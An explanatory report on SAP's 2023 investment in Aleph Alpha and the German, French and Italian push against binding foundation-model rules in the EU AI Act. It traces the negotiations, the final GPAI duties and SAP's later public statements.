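# SAP, Aleph Alpha and German industry's opposition to foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

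## The funding round and the negotiations over foundation models

SAP, Europe's largest software group, is based in Walldorf in south-western Germany and makes software that large companies use to run their accounts, purchasing and payroll. In November 2023, SAP and other big German companies joined a funding round of more than $500 million for Aleph Alpha, a start-up in nearby Heidelberg that developed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Union was then in the last stage of negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. In the same weeks as the funding round, the governments of Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for large language models in the Act and said developers should regulate themselves. Whether the investment and the governments' position were connected is disputed, and the timing alone does not settle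 the question.

Most people in the 2023 debate spoke of foundation models, meaning AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for much the same thing. A developer can build products on its own model or license it to a downstream provider, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. SAP is often a downstream provider, and its stake in Aleph Alpha also made it part-owner of a developer.

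### Aleph Alpha and the search for German investors

Jonas Andrulis, a former engineer at SAP and Apple, started Aleph Alpha in 2019. He pitched applications for European companies with security and data privacy in mind, according to Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (2023) reported that by November 2023 the firm had three models, called Luminous, with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They took images as input and worked in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The company lacked money, having raised about €28 million in venture capital.

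Officials at Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK) compared that €28 million with Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI in *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), a briefing dated 18 April for a 45-minute video call with large companies and AI start-ups two days later. They also cited a study by the German AI association, which the ministry had helped to fund. According to the study, 73 per cent of large AI models since 2017 came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. The officials feared that German firms would become mere users of American products, tied to their suppliers and forced to hand over sensitive data.

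They proposed private investment as the remedy. According to the talking points, the hosts were to stress that companies had their own interest in reacting, that investments had to come quickly and that the "window of opportunity" would close. The officials noted that in many companies only the technology chiefs had grasped the importance of large models, so the call was meant to reach the board members who decide on investments. The hosts were to avoid mentioning state funding unless someone else raised it, because the budget was in doubt.

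The briefing is good evidence that the government wanted German companies to invest in German models more than six months before the Aleph Alpha round, but it is much weaker evidence about SAP. It names none of the companies on the call (a list of participants was to follow). It also contains no request to back Aleph Alpha in particular, and mentions the company's Luminous as one example of a relatively successful German model. There is no hint of a bargain over regulation. The AI Act is mentioned once, when the officials warn that without its own foundation models Germany would have less influence over how well models fit regulatory requirements.

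### The round of November 2023

On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had signed its Series B round, the second large round in a start-up's usual sequence. Three investors led it:

- Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), an AI business park in Heilbronn;
- Bosch Ventures, the venture capital arm of the engineering group Bosch;
- the companies of Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland.

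SAP was one of four further new investors, alongside the American hardware maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the consultancy Christ&Company and Burda Principal Investments. Earlier backers also put in more. The money was to pay for research on foundation models, product features for business-critical settings and sales through selected partners. Aleph Alpha sought customers with sensitive data, in fields like healthcare, finance and government, and promised them "sovereign" AI that they could run under their own control. Robert Habeck, the economy minister and vice-chancellor, appeared with the investors in Berlin. The official photograph also includes Thomas Saueressig of SAP's executive board.

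The company first gave the total only in dollars, and the reported euro figures differ. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023) reported €466 million, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt. Osborne Clarke (2023), the law firm that advised Aleph Alpha on the deal, gave €486 million. Aleph Alpha later gave €470 million, which it said was worth more than $500 million on the day of signing. Exchange rates explain the difference between €466 million and €470 million. The €486 million figure may be a mistake, because it implies a rate of about $1.03 to the euro, lower than the euro traded that autumn.

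A more important question is what the money consisted of. The announcement did mention "a substantial investment in applied research by Ipai", commitments to joint business development and "preconsumption licenses", which are licences that investors agree to buy in advance. It put no amount on any of them. The split became clear only in the summer of 2024, when The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) gave it with comments from the company:

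| Component | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Equity (money paid for shares) | €110 million | 23% |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64% |
| Order commitments | €60 million | 13% |

Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, reported the same amounts for equity and research and described the research money as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, averaging €30 million a year. The grant went to a separate research company owned by a non-profit foundation, and Aleph Alpha has an exclusive licence to sell the results. Bergen wrote that Aleph Alpha confirmed this structure only well after the funding round. But the Financial Times had already reported in November 2023 that only a quarter of the sum was equity, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, which reproduces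 an investigation by the business magazine Capital.

The company's books support the lower number. Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* shows a capital reserve (roughly, what shareholders have paid in above the face value of their shares) of €138.5 million at the end of 2024. Subtracting the €28 million from earlier rounds leaves about €110 million. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates German industry's stake. Nearly two thirds of the package was a grant from one billionaire's foundation, and the €110 million came from all the shareholders in the round, including venture funds.

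### SAP's share

SAP has never published what it paid, and the only figure comes from before the deal. *German AI Startup Aleph Alpha to Get Backing from Intel, SAP* (Anishchuk, 2023) relayed a Handelsblatt report of 30 June 2023, based on unnamed sources, that SAP would invest around €10 million. That figure was for a different round then under discussion, worth a little over €100 million, which the chipmaker Intel would have led at a valuation of around €450 million. Intel did not take part; Bergen reports that Aleph Alpha walked away from its offer.

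SAP's annual filing for 2023 indicates that its stake was below 5 per cent. The filing includes *Scope of Consolidation, Subsidiaries and Other Equity Investments*, a list of every company in which SAP held at least 5 per cent, and Aleph Alpha is not on it. That fits the newspaper's figure, since €10 million at a valuation of €450 million would buy a little over 2 per cent. In January 2026, heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* put the founder's stake at 28 per cent, Schwarz's at just under 14 and Bosch's at around six, but gave no figure for SAP.

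The November announcement suggested that SAP was a new investor, but in July 2023 SAP had already announced "strategic direct investments" in Aleph Alpha and two North American developers, Anthropic and Cohere, again without disclosing amounts. (Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to combine in September 2026, according to Soltys (2026), *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*.) SAP may have made two payments, one in summer and one in autumn. More likely it made one, announced in July and included in the larger round when that closed. Allen & Overy, SAP's lawyers, described a single investment and presented it together with the $500 million.

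If that is right, the November announcement added little or no SAP money. It added a consortium, a very large headline figure and a joint appearance with the economy minister. SAP would also have chosen to invest about four months before the negotiations over foundation models broke down, so its decision could not have been a response to the breakdown. By July, though, the European Parliament had voted for strict rules on these models, and any investor who followed Brussels knew that regulation was coming.

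### The AI Act up to October 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and leaving most other uses alone. It contained no rules for models without a fixed purpose, which did not clearly fit into any of these categories.

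EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit and take turns holding the presidency. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Council's position became stricter over time. Under Slovenia's presidency in 2021, the text still exempted general-purpose AI unless someone put it to a use that the Act covered. France's presidency added some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency proposed applying all the high-risk duties. The position the governments adopted in December 2022 put these rules in an Article 4b and left the Commission to adapt them later through implementing acts. The Council therefore had a common position that regulated general-purpose AI in some form a year before Germany, France and Italy objected to rules for foundation models.

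The Parliament went further in June 2023. Its Article 28b applied to the foundation model itself, before anyone had built it into a product, and regardless of the risk of any later use. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
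- use only training data that had gone through proper checks, for instance for bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved;
- limit energy use, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database;
- give downstream providers the documentation that they needed to meet their own duties.

Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. None of these duties depended on the size of the model or the company, so Aleph Alpha would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

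That changed in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree the final text of a law. At the session of 24 October 2023, under the Spanish presidency, the negotiators moved towards tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavy ones only for the most powerful. Parliament thereby gave up its plan for uniform rules. Under the presidency's draft of 5 November, every developer would have to provide technical documentation on a model's performance and limits and prove that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Taylor Wessing observed that the heavy tier would mainly have affected leading providers from outside Europe.

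The definition of "most powerful" remained open. The Council wanted the Commission to set it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. The draft also required providers of general-purpose systems to give their business customers the information they needed for high-risk uses, which would benefit downstream providers.

### The non-paper and the December deal

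Aleph Alpha announced its funding round the day after that draft. The talks broke down three days later, on 9 November. In a technical working group of the Council, Germany, France and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributed the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, naming Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral. It did not name SAP, and it described the companies' fears about competition but cited no specific contact between them and a ministry.

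The three governments then put their position into a non-paper, an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) covered it on 20 November. The non-paper's central phrase was "mandatory self-regulation". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies large and small would choose whether to sign a code of conduct, but the code would bind those that did.

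Developers would write model cards, short documents describing a model's function, capabilities and limits. An AI governance body would draw up guidelines for the cards and check how developers used them. There would be no sanctions at first. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that a system of penalties could follow if breaches of the code persisted after an unspecified time. A European authority might then monitor compliance, and it was to make suspected violations public. The governments justified this by arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology.

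On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept the two tiers and softened the duties. Codes of practice would show developers how to comply, and the text mentioned no sanctions. The Spanish presidency included the compromise in a draft for the member states' ambassadors dated 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft set the first numerical thresholds for the top tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These were 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the calculations used to train a model, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer whose model met either threshold would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

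The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept binding duties for every GPAI model and added fines, so the three governments lost on the main point. Compared with the November draft, the deal lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOPs, which brings more models into the top tier. But it limited the duty to run standardised evaluations to that tier, whereas the draft had imposed it on all GPAI models. The number of business users also became one of several criteria that the Commission may weigh when it designates a model. The documentation duties look like a legally binding version of the non-paper's model cards, though the presidency had proposed such duties before the non-paper existed.

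### The final rules and their dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 53 requires the provider of any GPAI model to:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
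- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Any provider can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it meets its duties. This code differs from the code of conduct proposed in the non-paper, which would have replaced legal duties altogether.

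The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs, though the provider may argue otherwise. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, Aleph Alpha's largest model of 2023, with 70 billion parameters, would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released that July, on two trillion. The 300-billion-parameter models on Aleph Alpha's roadmap would have needed between five and six trillion, a more attainable amount. The Luminous models on sale when the round closed, however, were almost certainly well outside the top tier, and would have been further outside it under the November draft.

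The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had no power to enforce the duties for the first year, during which the EU amended the Act. The Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI" on 19 November 2025, and a provisional agreement on it followed on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026.

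The amendment gave relief mainly to companies with high-risk systems, whose deadlines move to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The GPAI duties kept their dates. SAIG, a Dutch-language guide written before the final vote, already listed them as outside the amendment, and the later summaries do not contradict it. Enforcement also began on schedule. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, told its members that the AI Office's full powers to investigate, enforce and impose sanctions had applied since 2 August 2026. Fines for providers of GPAI models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

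The amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The rule does not cover companies that build their products on another developer's model, as SAP often does.

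## The case for regulating uses instead of models

For months before the three governments' non-paper, German business associations had argued, as it did, that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. The associations' position papers give the reasoning that the short non-paper omits, but they disagreed about how much model developers should still have to do.

### Risk and purpose

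Customers adapt a foundation model to tasks its developer may never hear of. One customer might use a language model to draft advertisements and another to summarise patients' files. The second customer can find out what harm an error could do and whether a doctor will check the summary, but the developer cannot. Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, concluded that moving the risk assessment to the developer would make the assessment significantly worse.

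In a footnote to its October 2023 position paper, Bitkom gave the example of a company that builds a skin-cancer detector and a system for handling job applications on the same foundation model. The detector must take account of skin colour, which considerably affects the risk of skin cancer, while the application system must ignore it. Parliament's Article 28b would have required the model's developer to reduce risks to fundamental rights before release. If the developer trained the model to disregard skin colour, the detector might miss tumours, but if the model stayed sensitive to it, the application system might discriminate. But the maker of each product knows whether that product should take account of skin colour.

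Patients and job applicants would still have had protection without rules for the model itself. The Commission's 2021 draft already treated recruitment systems as high-risk, along with products such as medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The makers of these systems and devices would have had heavy duties whatever model they used. For those who wanted to regulate uses, Article 28b added a second assessment by the model's developer, which knew less about how the product would be used.

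In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) applied the same reasoning to illegal content, arguing that whether a text is unlawful or falls under freedom of expression depends on context the developer does not know. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called the article "an inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility" in a contribution to the German AI Association's *The EU AI Act*, published in July 2023. He argued that a developer could not even assess bias in its data sources without knowing the intended use. He also argued that a model's environmental impact depends on the infrastructure of the companies that deploy it. That is true of running a model but not of training it, which the developer does itself.

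### Cost, trade secrets, copyright and independence

The associations also made economic arguments, which would hold even if developers could foresee every use. The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 small AI companies and entrepreneurs, expected big American and Chinese firms to cope with any regulation and even to ask for more, because it keeps competitors out. It added that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered rules for foundation models, so nobody had estimated what they would cost developers. The associations' own positions on foundation models also contain no figure for the cost of compliance.

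Andrulis also complained of legal uncertainty in a written statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament. He wrote that the drafts contained many undefined legal terms. Standard-setting bodies and supervisors would have to define them, and the European Court of Justice would settle their meaning only years later. He said customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations.

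The cost argument was strongest against Parliament's uniform duties. It became much weaker once the Spanish presidency proposed to reserve the heavy duties for the most powerful models, which came mainly from large American companies. After the December deal, Table.Media's opinion piece *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) argued that the two tiers benefited European start-ups and did not harm companies such as Aleph Alpha. Yet the BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules, as Table.Media reported on 17 November. Either they expected European developers to reach the upper tier before long, or they objected to rules for models on principle. DigitalEurope, a federation whose members include SAP, appealed on behalf of young European developers with the words "Let's not regulate them out of existence" in a letter covered in *Businesses,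 tech groups warn EU against overregulating AI foundation models*.

The dispute over trade secrets was mostly about how developers would disclose information. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (July 2023) accepted technical documentation as long as it protected trade secrets. Under Article 28b, most of the documentation would have gone to authorities and business customers rather than the public, although some customers could also be competitors.

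On copyright, the associations pointed to existing law. The EU's Copyright Directive of 2019 lets companies analyse works by machine without asking permission, unless the rightsholder opts out. The BDI therefore saw no gap for the AI Act to fill. Bitkom considered it unfeasible to summarise protected training data because there was too much material and there were too many different copyright laws worldwide. Andrulis called compliance with global copyright law "virtually impossible", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. An opt-out is also of little use to authors who cannot find out whether a developer has respected it, and Parliament's summary would have helped them start checking.

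The German government sided with the associations on this point, with a reservation. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 8 November that the ministry regarded copyright as separate from the AI Act, and pointed to a review of the directive due in 2026. But she also called transparency a necessary basis for any solution, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). At the same session, Parsa Marvi, speaking for the chancellor's Social Democrats, backed Parliament's demand that developers disclose their use of protected works.

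Some opponents of foundation-model rules argued that Europe needed its own models to be independent. Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI Association, warned that the EU would become "dangerously dependent on foreign technology" if it regulated after American and Chinese companies had secured their lead. A week after the committee's session on copyright, Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CDU/CSU cited the same figures on American and Chinese dominance that the economy ministry had used in April. He said the better question was how to get more models from Europe, not how to regulate the few that existed. But rules for everyone who sells models in the EU would bind OpenAI as well as Aleph Alpha, and many European companies buy their models from others. Leicht (2023) argued in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation* that, given the structure of the European AI industry, a strong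 regulatory focus on foundation models would benefit it economically.

### What each association asked for

In September the BDI wanted the law to include limited rules for models. It conceded that the final Act needed "a suitable strategy" for AI without a specific purpose. It asked the negotiators to limit the risk assessment to risks that a developer already knows and can identify concretely, though a few lines later it asked them to delete part of the same provision. It said that governments should define risks to democracy. But the BDI also warned that product makers could not meet their own duties if the developer kept the relevant information to itself. It therefore accepted "limited information obligations", for instance to help explain a system's output.

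Bitkom's position hardened between July and October. In July it wanted to remove the duties to monitor risks, reduce bias, evaluate the model, save energy and prevent illegal content, but keep those for technical documentation, instructions and a quality management system. By October it rejected Parliament's approach as a whole. It welcomed a statement by the German government and a non-paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland. Bitkom wrote that both aimed to remove foundation models from the Act.

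Bitkom wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI systems instead of models. It defined these systems as directly usable applications for tasks such as translation or image recognition. Under its proposal, providers could avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. A customer who wanted such a use could take over the duties by contract, and the provider would then have to supply the necessary information.

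The German government already wanted foundation models out of the Act in October, before Aleph Alpha announced its funding round and before the talks broke down. The funding announcement cannot have prompted that position, although lobbying earlier in the year could have.

On 30 November the German AI Association (2023) agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications. It opposed a special tier for powerful models and specific copyright provisions. But it asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers, and supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise where it gave developers duties towards downstream providers. The association explained that companies deploying models outnumber those developing them and are often small. Its members included both developers and buyers of models, and a voluntary code was not enough for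 the buyers.

### The statement that Aleph Alpha joined

Aleph Alpha took a more demanding public position than Bitkom. On 24 October, the day the trilogue moved towards a tiered approach, it joined two other AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, in signing the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The forum represents Europe's AI companies and associations. The signatories complained of bureaucracy and vague requirements, but said they did not oppose a multi-tiered approach.

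They proposed basing developers' obligations partly on how open their models were. Every developer would document its model, training data, training code and settings, known risks, evaluation results and environmental impact, and carry out internal adversarial testing (red-teaming). Developers who published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of "closed" models would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks. Outside testers vetted by the AI Office would have to look for weaknesses in these models before release, and independent auditors would check compliance afterwards.

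Less than four weeks later the three governments asked for much less in their non-paper, the Italian, French and German governments' *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023):

| | Statement of 24 October | Non-paper |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed, including training data and code | Model card on function, capabilities and limits |
| Internal red-teaming | For all models | An example of what a model card could report |
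| Outside testing before release | For closed models | None |
| Later checks | Independent auditors, for closed models | A governance body "could check" the model cards |
| Tiers | Acceptable, but not by computing power | Rejected |

Aleph Alpha had not published its Luminous models, so the proposal would probably have classed them as closed. The signatories allowed for trade secrets in their definition of openness but did not say how much a developer could withhold and still count as open.

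The signatories objected most firmly to using FLOPs to identify "very capable" models, but part of their objection was mistaken. They took the unit to mean floating-point operations per second, which measures a processor's speed, and linked it to ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) on which developers mainly train large models. The relevant measure for a threshold is the total number of operations used in training, which tends to rise with a model's capabilities, contrary to the signatories' claim of "no correlation".

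The mistake does not undermine their other objections. Computing power does not measure risk directly, legislators would have to keep updating the threshold, and developers might find ways around it. Much of the industry soon made similar complaints. Some thirty organisations wrote in November that the concept of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). DOT Europe and five other technology associations objected that the criteria had no clear link to risk.

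Openness is a doubtful substitute for computing power, because anyone can misuse a published model. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, raised this problem at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November. Daniela Brönstrup, an official who was there, told the Bundestag committee that open models were transparent but could also give attackers a way in.

In private, Aleph Alpha took a harder line. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying in Brussels, the campaign group LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only the application of models. The two positions are compatible if the October statement was a fallback, and its signatories did offer it as "a possible middle ground". The governments did not copy the company's public position, since they left out the outside tests and audits.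 Their principle matches the one in the lobbying papers, but it also matches Bitkom's papers and the approach of the Commission's first draft, so the wording alone cannot establish whose argument persuaded them.

### The ministers' reasons

Habeck mostly warned against excessive regulation. After French, German and Italian officials met with industry in October, he said, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." In November he feared that Europe could end up with "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road", the Qatar Tribune's *Germany's Habeck urges sensible AI rules ahead of digital summit* reported. He also called for "a sensible AI regulation at European level" in a Bitkom podcast, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Digital summit government wants sensible AI regulation*.

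Volker Wissing, the digital minister, argued that Germany had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to be among the world's leading AI countries. The Paypers' *France, Germany, and Italy agree on AI regulation* attributed the same reason to German officials without naming Wissing. His deputy, Daniela Kluckert, told the Bundestag committee that Wissing had considered it especially important to stress the opportunities of AI at the Bletchley Park summit.

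Christmann explained the government's position more precisely on 15 November, six days after the talks broke down. She said the government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. For development, it wanted "regulation" (*Regulierung*) on transparency and general information, and she noted that Parliament had proposed similar things, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). She did not mention self-regulation in that answer. Within days, the government had signed a non-paper that left even transparency to a code of conduct.

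In these remarks, neither minister explained why a developer should not have to test its own model. Habeck's comparison even suggests that it should, since drivers have to follow traffic law but car manufacturers also have to make sure that the brakes work.

### Flaws that only the developer can find or fix

Some flaws exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Corporate Europe Observatory gives the example of structural biases in training data, such as racism or ableism, which developers build into the model. The tumour detector in Bitkom's example may be poor at recognising tumours on dark skin if the underlying model's training images show mostly light skin. The detector's maker may notice this in tests, and may reduce the problem by training the model further on better images. But it cannot inspect training data it has never seen or rebuild the underlying model. The model's developer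 can do both, and fixing the flaw there benefits every customer.

The makers of the detector and of the application system both need the developer to tell them how strongly the model responds to skin colour and how accurate it is for different groups. The example proves that a developer cannot decide the right behaviour for every product, but the developer may still be able to measure how its model behaves.

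Verfassungsblog (2023) described foundation models as the main building blocks of more specialised applications, so a defect in one model can reach many products at once. Detlef Eckert, a consultant quoted by the German AI Association in July, saw this wide use as a reason against regulating the technology itself. He argued that because generative AI would be part of almost every application, regulating it would mean regulating all AI and no longer just the high-risk uses.

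Some of the best evidence for duties on developers comes from industry. Sina Youn of super.ai, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract information from documents, said that her firm had "to hope that OpenAI will perform the required actions" and asked what would happen to its own liability if OpenAI did not. Bitkom wrote in July that deployers lacked both the data and the know-how to take over the developer's duties. The German AI Association warned in November that without enough documentation, deployers faced a liability risk "that they cannot adequately manage". Customers might then prefer the largest developers, which can afford to promise cover against legal claims. A lack of rules could therefore hurt European developers too, which weakens the argument from independence.

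The associations were right to object to part of Article 28b, because a developer cannot sensibly predict how its model will affect democracy or the rule of law through products that do not yet exist. Their case against documentation, data checks and general tests is much weaker, because developers can do these without knowing every later use. In July the German AI Association had itself proposed standard model tests, designed and supervised by a certification authority. The three governments also listed bias studies and red-teaming among the possible contents of a model card, which makes sense only if developers can carry them out.

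The argument for regulating uses also does not show that the remaining duties should be voluntary. The non-paper provided for a body that could check the model cards and for sanctions at a later stage, so Verfassungsblog was slightly unfair to object that self-regulation came with no external check and no sanctions. But until sanctions were available, a customer whose supplier withheld information would have had little to rely on beyond its contract.

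## What SAP said and where its interests lay

SAP needs such information as a customer, and it has also invested in companies that would have to supply it. Its investments and its associations' papers are not statements of SAP's own view.

### Autumn 2023

None of the press reports, association papers and register entries cited here contains a statement by SAP from autumn 2023 on the non-paper or on rules for foundation models, though SAP may have made one elsewhere. It did discuss the AI Act privately, in a video call on 7 September 2023 with Maurits-Jan Prinz, who worked in the private office of Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner. The call is listed in LobbyFacts' *SAP*, which republishes data from the EU's transparency register.

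The published record lists the subject as "discussion on AI Act" but doesn't include what SAP argued. It covers only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, so SAP may also have spoken to the officials who worked on the text. The call is weak evidence that SAP influenced the non-paper, because the opposition to binding rules came from three national governments, not the Commission.

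SAP belonged to two associations that campaigned against strict rules, Bitkom in Berlin and DigitalEurope in Brussels. Its February 2024 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2024), lists 60 memberships, including associations for amusement parks and the confectionery trade. The German AI Association is not among them, and the BDI appears only through two specialised initiatives, on space and health. The letter in which the BDI and MEDEF opposed two-tier rules is therefore a poor guide to SAP's opinion. Bitkom's papers are a better one, but a company can belong to an association without agreeing with every paper it publishes.

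SAP named no bills in that entry, as the register did not yet require it to. The entry closest in time to the negotiations therefore does not show what SAP wanted from them.

### Why SAP invested in three developers

SAP said in a July 2023 press release that its investments in Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and Cohere supported an "open ecosystem", in which it would use the best available technology to build AI into its whole product range. It already had AI partnerships with Microsoft, Google Cloud and IBM, and more than 26,000 of its cloud customers were using its AI functions.

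All three developers had something to offer a maker of business software. Aleph Alpha, already an SAP partner, let customers install its models on their own premises. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, had built the assistant Claude, which follows a set of principles written by its designers. Cohere, based in San Francisco and Toronto, made models that companies could run in any provider's cloud or on their own site. SAP thus invested in both Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which later made a deal with each other. The press release does not mention the AI Act or regulation in general.

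Mastering SAP, a trade publication for SAP users, covered the November round in *SAP Backs Aleph Alpha’s $500m Series B Round*. The article repeats the reasons SAP gave in July for investing and adds no new ones. It quotes Aleph Alpha's founder and a manager from Schwarz Group, but nobody from SAP.

SAP's choice of companies makes more sense for a buyer that wants a range of models and good relations with their developers than for an investor trying to protect a German champion. Such an investor would hardly have bought stakes in two of the champion's North American competitors on the same day.

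SAP's investments in Aleph Alpha and Anthropic also gave it a mixed interest in the two-tier system that negotiators were discussing that autumn. Aleph Alpha would have escaped the heavier duties, at least at first, while Anthropic was among the developers most likely to face them.

### Klein's remarks from 2024 to 2026

Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive since 2020, spoke to the American broadcaster CNBC on 22 October 2024, almost three months after the Act came into force. NBC DFW carried the interview under the title *SAP boss warns against regulating AI*. Klein wanted Europe to consider the outcome of the technology but "not to regulate the AI technology itself". To explain why, he asked how European start-ups could compete with those in China, the rest of Asia and the United States if Europe regulated the technology.

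This is the same principle as the non-paper's, stated eleven months later. But in the published remarks Klein did not mention foundation models, name a provision he wanted to change or complain that the Act hurt SAP. The article also omits SAP's investments in AI start-ups, one of them European, which are relevant because the argument was made on behalf of start-ups.

In July 2025 Klein gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung with Roland Busch, the chief executive of the engineering group Siemens. Both called for a revision of the AI Act, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). The harshest words came from Busch:

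- Busch called the AI Act a key reason why Europe was falling behind, and described the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data and on switching between cloud providers, as "toxic" for digital business models.
- Busch had also refused to sign an open letter asking for a delay to the AI rules, because it did not go far enough.
- Klein warned against copying American spending on data centres, since a lack of infrastructure was not Europe's main problem.

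Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* divides the remarks between the two men in the same way and adds that both wanted to reform the data rules before investing in data centres. Neither article attributes to Klein any objection to the duties for GPAI models, which were to apply less than three weeks later. It is therefore fair to say that SAP attacked the AI Act in the joint appeal, but not that it attacked the rules for foundation models.

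SAP took a calmer tone with its customers. In its *EU AI Act Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), dated 10 December, SAP committed to complying with the Act and said it had signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the law. It was sorting its AI functions into the Act's risk categories by their intended purpose and the setting in which customers use them.

The pattern of July 2025 was repeated in the summer of 2026, when Busch told *Welt am Sonntag* that regulation must not slow the development of AI. He estimated that a law like the AI Act takes perhaps two years to pass, and that the models may advance six or eight times in that period, according to trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026).

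Klein's best-documented statements that August were on other subjects. *SAP-Chef zu KI-Transformation* (2026) reported that he called for more speed because of American and Chinese competition and said SAP now had to deliver specialised AI. According to Dobler (2026), in *Digitale Souveränität*, he also argued that Europe's digital sovereignty depends more on talent and control of data than on data centres. He had made a similar point about infrastructure a year earlier, and the argument suits a company that sells software.

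### The entries in the lobby register

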